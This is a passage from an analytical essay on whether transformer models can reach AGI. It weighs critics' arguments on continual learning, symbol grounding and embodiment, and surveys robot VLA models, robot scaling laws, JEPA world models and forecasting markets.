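Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of this kind, and he called the result "extraordinarily" vindicating. The evidence suggests that explicit symbols help with unfamiliar problems, as he said, but it gives less support to his claim that AI would need a paradigm shift to use them well. If GPT-6 Astra is an ordinary transformer that learned through training to write its own notation, no such shift was necessary. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the design for outsiders to be sure,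 which Marcus (2026) complains about in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*.

Marcus's definition of a paradigm shift also makes the dispute hard to settle. In 2022 he said he would count an LLM that was only one part of a larger architecture, with a memory in which it could store and look up symbolic statements. That is degree 3 on the five-step scale, and a model with a good harness now comes close to it. Marcus could therefore say the shift has happened, while OpenAI could say it has only improved the existing approach.

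Marcus's main remaining doubt is about GPT-6 Astra's robustness. He suspects that the model does best where a program can check the answer, and that people will find many failures in open-ended work. He wrote this the day the model came out and called his verdict very tentative. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi considers more intelligent but in many ways less useful (*AI #197*).

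Slow adoption outside programming might support Marcus's view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejects the explanation that businesses are slow to adopt new technology, and argues that the models lack abilities they need to be widely valuable. Cost, regulation and security could also slow adoption, so sales figures don't show which ability is missing. Patel himself expects AGI within a decade or two.

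### Can a model keep learning?

An LLM's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it can learn on the job only from its context, the text it can draw on at that moment. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. To compensate, developers use longer contexts, files of notes and compaction, in which the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

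In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) thinks this confuses information with knowledge. Notes can remind a model of a customer's name or the cause of a bug. But no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, because the notes would depend on concepts that the expert spent 20 years learning and the teenager doesn't understand.

Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which developers train an LLM on text stripped of linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context and give it hard problems that go beyond the books. He predicts that the LLM would fail, while a person with the same books would succeed after some weeks or months.

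His reason has to do with how a transformer computes. To produce each token, it passes information up through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred. Later layers can use what earlier layers worked out, but information can't travel back down within a single pass. In linear algebra, for example, students have to understand matrices before eigenvectors. They can spend a week on matrices until the ideas are familiar, and then start on eigenvectors with brains that have been changed by that study. The LLM has to make sense of the whole chain of ideas again for every token, with the same weights.

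#### The reply from chains of thought

A reader replied that a model can get around this limit by writing. It can put a result into words, which enter the first layer on the next pass, so the number of consecutive steps is almost unlimited. The model also stores the keys and other values that attention computes for earlier tokens. The reader argued that a good explanation in the context can therefore affect later tokens in much the same way as a change in the weights.

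Byrnes answered that the model's own notes are just more pages of the textbook, so if it can't understand the textbook in one pass, it won't understand its notes either. Each pass also has to reduce its result to a single token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token carries at most about 17 bits, while the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers.

Neither side can settle this by argument. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, as the reader suggested, and an explanation can run to thousands of tokens. But nobody has shown that this works for a whole field of knowledge. Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

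Another reader cited a published case in which researchers trained a transformer on records of other agents learning to play games. The transformer seemed to have learned how to learn without further changes to its weights. Byrnes replied that it might only have learned the teacher's final strategy. To check, he suggested ending the records before the teacher had mastered the game and seeing whether the transformer went on to surpass the teacher. The reader agreed that the chart they had been discussing didn't rule out Byrnes's explanation.

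#### How much lasting learning does AGI need?

Byrnes sets a very high standard. He imagines sealing a group of AI systems in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years and finding new sciences and schools of philosophy when it opens. Most people never create a new science, so if AGI only has to do most cognitive work as well as people do, it may need mainly concepts already in its training data.

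Most jobs still involve some lasting learning. A new employee learns over several months how a company works, who makes decisions and why the old software behaves strangely. Byrnes thinks LLMs do badly in this kind of setting, where many unfamiliar details depend on one another. Long contexts and good notes might be enough for some jobs but not others. A realistic test would be to give a model a single job for a year and see whether it improved as much as a person would.

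#### Attempts to close the gap

Some researchers are trying to store recent experience in a model's weights. In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, which uses a second network to read a document and immediately generate a small adjustment to an LLM's weights. The LLM can then use the document's contents without keeping the text in its context. The adjustment is small because it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adjustment of rank 8 needs 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many.

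Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. It stores what a document says, but he doubts that repeated adjustments would build up into new fields of knowledge. Small adjustments may run out of capacity, and larger ones risk catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Developers can avoid much of this forgetting by retraining on old and new data together, but that is slow and expensive. They already do something similar between model versions, so a product like ChatGPT does learn from experience over the years, with engineers choosing what it learns.

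Other people expect simpler methods to help a lot. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes, summaries and longer contexts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using them. It also gives an example of a model misusing notes. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, treated notes at the start of its context as important even when they were irrelevant to the task, while Claude ignored them.

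Anthropic's leaders have been optimistic about continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei as saying there was some evidence that it is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 results from September don't support this optimism very well, since GPT-6 Astra's score differed by 37 points depending on how software preserved its memory, even within single games.

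Measuring progress is also difficult, because a system can repeat a new fact without having absorbed it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces *ImprintBench*, which tests whether a system can combine new facts with old knowledge, drop outdated beliefs, and use a fact when nobody has mentioned it directly. For example, if a company changes its supplier, a system that has absorbed the news should change its delivery estimates without a reminder. Even a perfect score would not show learning in Byrnes's sense, because the test covers new information rather than new fields.

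### What would change the critics' minds?

The gap has narrowed most for unfamiliar puzzles and for long tasks with reliable feedback. Models still need far more training data than children do, and lasting learning remains the critics' best case. Some of them said in advance what they thought LLMs couldn't do, or what would count as progress:

| Critic | Prediction or test | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
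| LeCun, 2022 | Not even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it | Chatbots could answer such questions within about a year |
| Marcus, 2022 | He would admit error in a video if a model that was just a bigger GPT-3 could understand whole novels and films | Nobody has built such a model |
| Marcus and Miles Brundage, 2024 | Ten tasks for AI | None achieved by September 2026, as far as Marcus knew |
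| Chollet, 2026 | Rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI | The gains came within six months |
| Byrnes, 2026 | An LLM trained without linear algebra couldn't build on it from textbooks | Nobody has run the experiment |

LeCun's prediction failed, but he could still argue that answering a question about a table isn't the same as understanding how tables behave. Marcus's 2022 test was a fair test of pure scaling, which few people still defend. It may never apply, because developers have since done much more than make their models bigger.

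The bet with Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, covers any kind of AI and runs until the end of 2027. Its tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing books that deserve a Pulitzer Prize. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of them look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Few people could win a Pulitzer, so a system could fail that task and still do most cognitive work as well as people do. Results on the easier tasks will be better evidence of whether a method is missing.

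Bakshi offers five predictions, each with a type of benchmark and a result that would disprove it. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment is more direct, because it tests the ability he thinks LLMs can't have. A laboratory could run it on a model much smaller than its best one. If the model succeeded, Byrnes would lose his main argument about lasting learning. If it failed, supporters of scaling could say that a larger model would have passed, and a laboratory would have to spend much more to find out.

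## Does general intelligence need a body?

Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would use only text. Other critics think text itself is the problem, because it leaves out too much of the world. They think a system has to see, touch and move things before it can become generally intelligent. This claim could mean three different things, each of which could be true without the other two.

| Claim | A case in which only this claim is true |
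|---|---|
| Understanding requires sensing and acting | Thought needs senses, but a simulated body supplies them cheaply, and AGI only has to do office work |
| Physical experience is the practical source of data that text lacks | A system could learn everything from text if people had written enough down, but they haven't, so it needs cameras or robots; AGI still only has to do office work |
| AGI must, by definition, do physical work | A language model learns all it needs from text, but people won't call it AGI until it can also fit a sink |

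Respondents to the 2012–13 poll may have had a similar distinction in mind when they chose embodied systems far more often than robotics.

### Can words mean anything without senses?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) compares a computer that only manipulates symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary alone. He thinks this would be impossible, because each entry leads only to more Chinese words and the person never reaches anything they understand. He thinks it would be difficult but possible for an adult who could draw on a first language and experience of the world, as people do when they decipher ancient scripts.

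Harnad proposes connecting the simplest symbols to the senses. The system first stores copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes horses cast on the eye, so it can judge how alike two views are. It then learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name for things with those features. Once the system has grounded some words this way, it can learn others from definitions. For example, if it can recognise horses and stripes, it can learn "zebra" from the definition "a horse with stripes".

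*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was arguing only against symbolic AI, and that he suggested neural networks as the part that would connect names to things. To use his argument against LLMs, a critic has to add that a network with only text as input is just as unable to make that connection as a program that follows rules.

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen the islands. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, and when the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can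 get by with a vague compliment. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

The bear example has turned out to be a poor prediction about LLMs. Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks because their training text describes both many times, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Bender and Koller could reply that the model still doesn't understand its advice, but if the advice is just as good without understanding, an AGI defined by the work it does wouldn't need it.

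In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues that thought doesn't require senses. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses and can't form mental images. He sees no contradiction in such a being judging that one plus one is two, or proving that there are infinitely many primes, so he considers it possible unless someone can show that all thinking depends on sensing. He examines five arguments for that dependence, including the theories that all concepts consist partly of sensory material and that all thinking involves the body. He finds each plausible for some thinking but not for all of it, since a concept like "red" may require sight but one like "two" probably doesn't.

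Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully grasp what "painful" or "loud" means, or what it is like to dance, and that its idea of space might be purely mathematical. Language would make up for some of these gaps. A system that has never met Barack Obama could still think about him if it picked up his name from people who use it, which is how most humans come to think about him.

His argument shows only what is possible in principle, and he doesn't claim that LLMs think. He also thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think. Helen Keller isn't a counterexample, because she was not born deafblind and always had touch, smell and taste. Human brains may need senses to begin thinking, even if a different kind of system can learn to think from a trillion words.

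#### Brooks and the order of evolution

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought AI researchers should have started with moving and reacting to the world rather than with language and reasoning. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and react well, but that human expertise came very quickly after that. Writing, for example, is only about 5,000 years old. He concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can cope with a changing world.

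Brooks built robots with no central model of their surroundings. One layer of simple circuits stopped the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards places it had detected. Each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly. The robot could sense its surroundings again whenever it needed to, so it didn't have to store a description of them.

Oren Etzioni argued in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for researchers who want to study complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments there cost less and require less expertise. Today's coding agents work in such environments. They run a program, read the error message and try something else, so they can act and get feedback without a body in the ordinary sense.

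LLMs also reversed the order Brooks expected, since they could write essays before any robot could reliably clear a table. This is strong evidence that engineers don't have to build an artificial animal first. Brooks's supporters can still argue that LLMs took a shortcut by learning from text written by people with bodies.

### What text-trained models learn about space

If text contains no information about the world it describes, a model trained only on text shouldn't have a usable representation of that world. Researchers can look for one with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a particular fact from the numbers inside a network.

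The classic experiment used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board or the rules. Using probes on the network's internal numbers, they could identify whether each square was empty, black or white with an error of under 2%, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it had been using its representation of the board to choose moves.

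LLMs trained on ordinary text can also learn about space. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids of text characters and a few examples of directions such as "left". The largest version could apply what it learned to related directions not in the examples. Chalmers cites work by Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that text-only models arrange colours and directions in nearly the same pattern as models that also train on images.

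Later results are more mixed. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared human and LLM ratings of about 4,400 words. The ratings covered emotional qualities, how strongly people experience each thing through each sense, and how much they use parts of the body such as the hands or feet. The models agreed well with people on the non-physical qualities, less well on the senses and least well on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to human ratings on vision. This is roughly what one would expect from Chalmers's argument, though the study used GPT-4 and other models of its generation, which are now old.

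In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. Its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best fit them differed between samples of solar systems. The model had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits but for little else.

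That experiment supports critics of LLMs who say that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an understanding of physics. But the model had trained on the movements of physical objects instead of on text, so the experiment also shows that training on observations of the world doesn't guarantee that understanding.

### How much does a four-year-old see?

LeCun's best-known argument for learning from the physical world is about the amount of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the total is:

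16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports LeCun's estimate that all the text on the internet also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and would take a person 400,000 years to read. That reading time is about right at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. A small child has therefore taken in about as much raw data as the largest language models.

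LeCun's earlier estimates gave the child a much bigger lead. In a 2024 interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast), he assumed a visual data rate of 20 megabytes a second and compared 10¹⁵ bytes of vision with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, a ratio of 50 to 1. He has since cut the vision figure to a tenth and raised the text figure fivefold. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checked the 2024 arithmetic, cited another estimate of about 2 megabytes a second, and added that the real information content was probably orders of magnitude lower.

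Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, so 2 megabytes a second works out at 8 bits a second per fibre. That is plausible, since *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* gives averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of retinal cells in guinea pigs, and about 2 to 3 for cells in rabbits. But neighbouring cells often send much the same signal, so adding up all the fibres exaggerates the total.

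The answer also depends on where in the visual system the data is measured. The table applies the estimates in *The restless brain*, a review of brain activity, to 16,000 hours of sight:

| Where the data is measured | Bits per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁶ bytes |
| The optic nerves, by LeCun's estimate | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Signals leaving the retina, by the review's estimate | 10⁶ | 7 × 10¹² bytes |
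| Signals reaching the input layer of the visual cortex | 10⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁰ bytes |
| Conscious awareness | 100 or fewer | 7 × 10⁸ bytes or fewer |

The comparison between four years of sight and LeCun's text corpus can favour either side, depending on where the visual data is measured. Four years of sight come to about 72 gigabytes at the visual cortex, less than a thousandth of the corpus, but the light reaching the retina over the same period carries about 700 times as much data as the corpus.

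Redundancy makes the comparison between text and video even less certain, because both are redundant but video is more so. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 equals 2.8 bits per token, and a token of ordinary text takes up about 32 bits, so a model with that loss could compress text to about a tenth of its size. Video often shrinks a hundredfold or more, because most of each frame repeats the previous one. Compressed size isn't a good measure of useful information either, since it includes details such as the exact flicker of every leaf. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks it contains a lot of information about how the world works. For example, a child learns something about gravity by watching many things fall, even though the falls look similar.

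People born blind provide a better test than any of these totals. They receive none of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes, yet they still learn language and reason about the physical world. They even learn a lot about colour. In a 2021 study by Kim and colleagues, blind and sighted adults had a similar understanding of why two lemons probably have the same colour and two cars may not.

Blind children develop general intelligence, so it can't depend on taking in large amounts of visual data. But they still touch, hear and move things, so their abilities don't show that a body is unnecessary. By most estimates, touch and hearing carry far less data than sight, which suggests that the kind of experience matters more than the amount of data. A baby who drops a spoon ten times is testing what happens when she lets go, which a camera recording the same drops can't do.

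### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement but very little time to improve abstract reasoning. People use the older skills without effort and can't explain how, so text contains little about them.

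LeCun (2024) said in a talk at Harvard that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, a 10-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table in one attempt, and a house cat can plan complex actions. According to The Next Web, he was still making this argument in 2026, when he said that there were no domestic robots and that no car could drive itself under all conditions.

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares Waymo with a teenager who learned to drive in 50 supervised hours. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads, plus billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager would have driven 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven about 130,000 times as far on real roads. This ratio exaggerates how much practice the cars needed, because Waymo kept adding miles after they were good enough to carry passengers.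 The teenager had also spent years walking around and watching traffic. LeCun would say this supports his case, since ordinary experience had prepared the teenager for a task they had never tried.

### How a robot turns pictures and words into movement

Engineers can also give a language model senses and a body. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, considers this a more straightforward reply to the embodiment objection than arguing about pure thinkers. The usual design is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. One example is π0, which the start-up Physical Intelligence released in 2024. It works as follows:

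1. Two or three cameras each take a picture. The model divides each picture into 256 patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers, as it does with a word.
2. The model turns an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into tokens. It also receives the current angles of the robot's joints.
3. A transformer already trained on images and text from the web processes all of this together. Attention can link the word "cup" to the patches that show the cup.
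4. A smaller network starts with random numbers and adjusts them in ten steps until they form a plan of 50 successive commands for the joints, covering about a second.
5. Ordinary control software turns the commands into motor movements. The robot carries out some or all of the plan, takes new pictures and starts again.

RT-2 represented a robot arm's movements as tokens, which allowed a language model to control the arm with almost no change to the model's design. The range of each movement was divided into 256 levels. If a hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way, each level covers about 0.4 millimetres. However, the largest version of RT-2 could output only a few commands a second.

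To train a VLA, people operate the robot by remote control while it records their commands. Because step 4 starts from a random number, the network has to learn how to get from that number to the operator's command. Suppose the operator moved the hand 4 centimetres and the random number was −2. During training, the network receives a point between them, such as the halfway point, 1, and has to output the whole distance from start to finish, 4 − (−2) = 6. Half the distance remains, so adding half of 6 to 1 gives the correct command, 4. In general, if a is the operator's command, r is the random number and t is the fraction of the distance covered, the network receives ta + (1 − t)r and has to output a − r.

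The robot learns by imitating its operators, so it learns best about situations they got into. If it knocks over a cup and no operator ever did, it has no example of what to do next.

### How well do robots handle unfamiliar places?

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5, the successor to π0, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in roughly 100 homes. The model did better in new homes as the company added more homes to the training data, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test home.

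Results from other tests vary widely:

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2 with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, 2023 | Its developers | 62% success, compared with 32% for its predecessor |
| V-JEPA 2 picking up and placing new objects in new places, 2025 | Its developers | 65–80% success |
| π0 on assorted tasks, 2025 | University of Pennsylvania | About 42% average progress over more than 300 trials |
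| BEHAVIOR Challenge, 50 household tasks in simulation, 2025 | An academic contest | 26% for the winner, including partial credit |

The robots did worse in the two tests that their developers didn't run, though the tasks and scoring differ too much for an exact comparison. Developers can choose tasks that suit their robots. The contest also used long tasks, in which uncorrected errors compound as they do for LLMs.

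Practice can help with that. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described a version that learned from its own attempts and human corrections as well as from demonstrations. On some of the hardest tasks, it completed more than twice as many jobs in a given time. This training method is a robotic version of the reinforcement learning that improved LLMs.

#### Is there a scaling law for robots?

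There is some evidence that robot learning follows a scaling law. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. At least for simple tasks, the variety of the training data mattered much more than the amount. Performance in new settings improved roughly as a power law with the number of different environments and objects in the data, while extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. With data that four people collected in one afternoon, robots succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in new environments.

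In November 2025, the start-up Generalist AI reported a power law for much larger amounts of data. It had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, about 17 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. If hours of experience were all that mattered, its robots should be at least as good as a small child with everyday objects. The law, which the company measured itself, predicts errors in copying actions. As with an LLM's loss, a steady fall in that error doesn't show which new tasks a robot will be able to do.

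V-JEPA 2, a version of LeCun's JEPA design, shows that a robot may not need much experience of its own. Transformer reports that a robot using the model learned to move specific objects on command without having seen them before. Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video and only about 62 hours of robot data. Because the model learned mostly by watching, the result supports LeCun's view that video contains what text lacks, but it gives little support to the idea that a system must learn by acting.

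#### Brooks's doubts about touch

Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, now thinks the industry is collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticises companies that hope to teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and video records nothing that they detect. In one experiment he describes, a person took about four times as long to light a match with anaesthetised fingertips. He argues that engineers have spent decades learning how to record sound and images for machine learning but have no comparable tradition for touch.

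Remote control is a rough test of this. If an operator can fold a shirt by watching through the robot's cameras, without feeling the cloth, the task doesn't require touch. Many of the demonstrations that VLAs learn from are collected this way. Brooks is more likely to be right about tasks that operators can't do remotely, such as finding a key in a full pocket. Companies can't collect good demonstrations of those tasks without better robot hands. If he is right, the obstacle is partly a lack of sensors, which a better learning algorithm wouldn't fix.

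### Do robots lead to general intelligence or inherit it?

Most of the general knowledge in today's robots comes from models trained on web data. In the RT-2 experiments, a similar network trained from scratch on robot data alone performed very badly. In the first phase of π0.5's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks, including other kinds of robot and the web. Without the web data, the robot was worse with kinds of object it had never handled. Chalmers notes that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt an LLM's internal representations to control a body, with only brief extra training.

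There is much less evidence that experience of the physical world improves general ability. Chalmers compares the text-only version of GPT-4 with the version that was also trained on images. Their scores on standardised exams, such as law school tests, were usually the same or very similar. He suspects that the second version's few small advantages came from facts that happened to be in the images. Images are only one part of embodiment, and this is an old model, but if sight improved reasoning, we would expect a bigger difference.

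A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with a large amount of robot data, and compare them on non-physical tasks. If the robot data improved planning or scientific reasoning, that would be good evidence that robotics is a route to AGI. If it improved only the handling of objects, robotics would look more like a use for general intelligence developed by other means.

LeCun could reply that robots inherit language models' gaps along with their knowledge, and that this is why robots still can't do what a 10-year-old can. He may be right, though his remedy depends mainly on learning from video, which requires cameras but not necessarily robots.

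### If AGI has to do physical work

Some definitions of AGI require a robot, regardless of the arguments about understanding or data. Two long-running Metaculus questions show how this affects forecasts. The question about "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well on SAT mathematics and explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question about the "first general AI system" requires a harder Turing test, high scores on exams and programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari by following the instructions.

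In late July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the weaker system in August 2028 and the stronger one in October 2032. The gap of just over four years doesn't measure how long robotics will take, because the stronger system's other requirements are harder too. Its date depends on whichever requirement takes longest. Someone who expects the software in 2029 and the model car in 2032 should answer 2032, but if a robot built the car next year, that answer would change to 2029.

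Sarma and colleagues note that by 2025, estimates on questions of this kind had fallen from about 50 years to about five, even where the criteria included robotics. Forecasters have evidently become more optimistic about robots as well as chatbots. But even the stronger question doesn't require a system that can do most physical jobs, because a robot that can assemble a model car might still be useless as a plumber or a nurse.

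The Manifold market on whether the first robotic AGI will use a transformer-like architecture stood at 31% in February 2026, two points higher than in June 2025, and still had eight traders. Under the market's rules, the system can include recurrent connections, external memory or approximate attention and still count, as long as its main cognitive component is transformer-like. A vision-language-action model such as π0 would probably qualify if it were intelligent enough.

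Manifold will also resolve the question as "no" if no robotic AGI exists before 2100, so the 31% is somewhat lower than the probability traders would give that a robotic AGI, if one arrives, would be a transformer. For example, a trader who thought 31% was the right price and gave an 85% chance to a robotic AGI by then would put that probability at 0.31 ÷ 0.85, or about 36%.

That is still less than the 44% in the market on whether the first AGI of any kind will be a transformer. The figure may be lower because a robotic AGI could arrive years after one that only does cognitive work, leaving more time for a new design to replace the transformer. With only eight traders, the difference could also be chance. One commenter asked what "at its core" means for a system that combines several transformers with other parts, and nobody has answered.

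## Which other approaches are already being tried?

If transformers fall short, a prototype of their replacement may already exist. Researchers are testing world models, agents that learn from experience, hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs, tiny networks that revise their own answers, and new kinds of memory. The more likely these approaches are to succeed, the less likely it is that AGI will come from a method nobody has formulated yet.

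### Predicting representations instead of pixels

One way to build a world model is to train it to generate the next frames of a video, pixel by pixel. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced plans at the start of 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world". But a model trained this way also has to guess unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass.

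LeCun's JEPA avoids this by predicting a summary of the scene. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained their model on video as follows:

1. They cut a clip into blocks two frames long and 16 pixels on each side, and hid some of the blocks.
2. A network called the encoder turned each visible block into a list of numbers, its representation.
3. A second network, the predictor, received these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks, and guessed the lists for the hidden blocks.
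4. Another copy of the encoder processed the whole clip and produced the lists that the predictor should have guessed. Training reduced the difference between the two.

This method has a weakness that language models don't have, which researchers call collapse. An LLM is trained to predict the next token, which comes from the text, while JEPA is trained to predict the output of an encoder that is itself being trained. If the encoder gives every clip the same list of numbers, say all zeros, the predictor can always output zeros and make no errors, even though the representation contains no information.

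Assran and colleagues prevented collapse by never training the second encoder directly. Its weights were a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights. This works in practice, but nobody fully understands why. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used an explicit penalty instead:

loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Here ẑ is the predicted representation of the next frame, z is the actual one, and Z is a whole batch of representations. SIGReg measures how far the batch is from a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in every direction. It projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the points follow a bell curve along each one. If the encoder had collapsed, the points would form a single spike along every direction, and the penalty would be large. The weight λ, normally 0.1, is the only setting that needs much tuning. The finished model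 had 15 million parameters, took a few hours to train on one chip, and planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders.

An encoder can also collapse partially. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes simulated scenes in which an arm pushes objects against a still background. An encoder can ignore the arm and the objects and still predict most of the picture well. The researchers trained the encoder so that a small network could work out from two successive representations which action had come between them. This restored planning with small encoders but not yet with larger ones. *PhyLatent* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a model predicts the same result for two actions with very different results. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) presents another method meant to stop encoders from discarding information about cause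 and effect. Researchers can therefore prevent total collapse but are still working out how to make the encoder keep what a planner needs.

### Robots that plan with JEPA

Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters to control a robot arm. It predicts the representation of the next frame from the current one and a proposed movement. A person supplies a photo of the goal. The system then uses the predictor to simulate 800 random movements, keeps those that bring the predicted representation closest to the goal's, and samples new movements near them. After ten rounds, the robot makes the best movement, takes a new picture and starts again. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, compared with four minutes using Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator.

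V-JEPA 2's 65–80% success rate at picking up and placing objects depended on extra help. The robot received photos of two intermediate stages, one with the object in its grip and one with the object near its destination. The researchers also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed the intermediate photos. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, using the encoder from Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues' *V-JEPA 2.1* (2026). They also tested two vision-language-action models from Physical Intelligence on the same tasks:

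| System | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Photo | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Photo | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The comparison is rough, because a photo and a sentence give a robot different information. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because its training data rarely included words like "lift". Even so, π0.5 was about twice as successful as the largest JEPA model at the hardest task.

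RoboJEPA also has a scaling law, which JEPA's supporters had lacked. The error in predicting a scene nine steps ahead was:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the compute used for training, E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models. With the published constants for real robots, E is 0.218, and the rest of the error falls from about 0.07 at 10²⁰ operations to 0.016 at 10²² and 0.005 in the largest run. More compute would therefore reduce the error very little with the same data and training method. However, E also fell when the researchers trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. They think further progress will mainly require more varied robot data.

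In simulated kitchens, models gained abilities in a definite order as compute increased. They could move a hand to a target after about 10²⁰ operations, and do so while holding an object after 3 × 10²⁰. They needed between 10²¹ and 10²² to get round an obstacle, and about 10²² to push an object towards a target. These experiments cover only short physical tasks, which are a long way from general intelligence. LeCun's supporters hope that similar models could predict the effects of abstract actions, such as launching a product in a new market.

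JEPA is at degree 4 on the novelty scale, but its encoder and predictor are both transformers. If JEPA led to AGI, LeCun could say that AGI had required a new paradigm, and people who had bet on a transformer at Manifold might also win.

### Learning from experience

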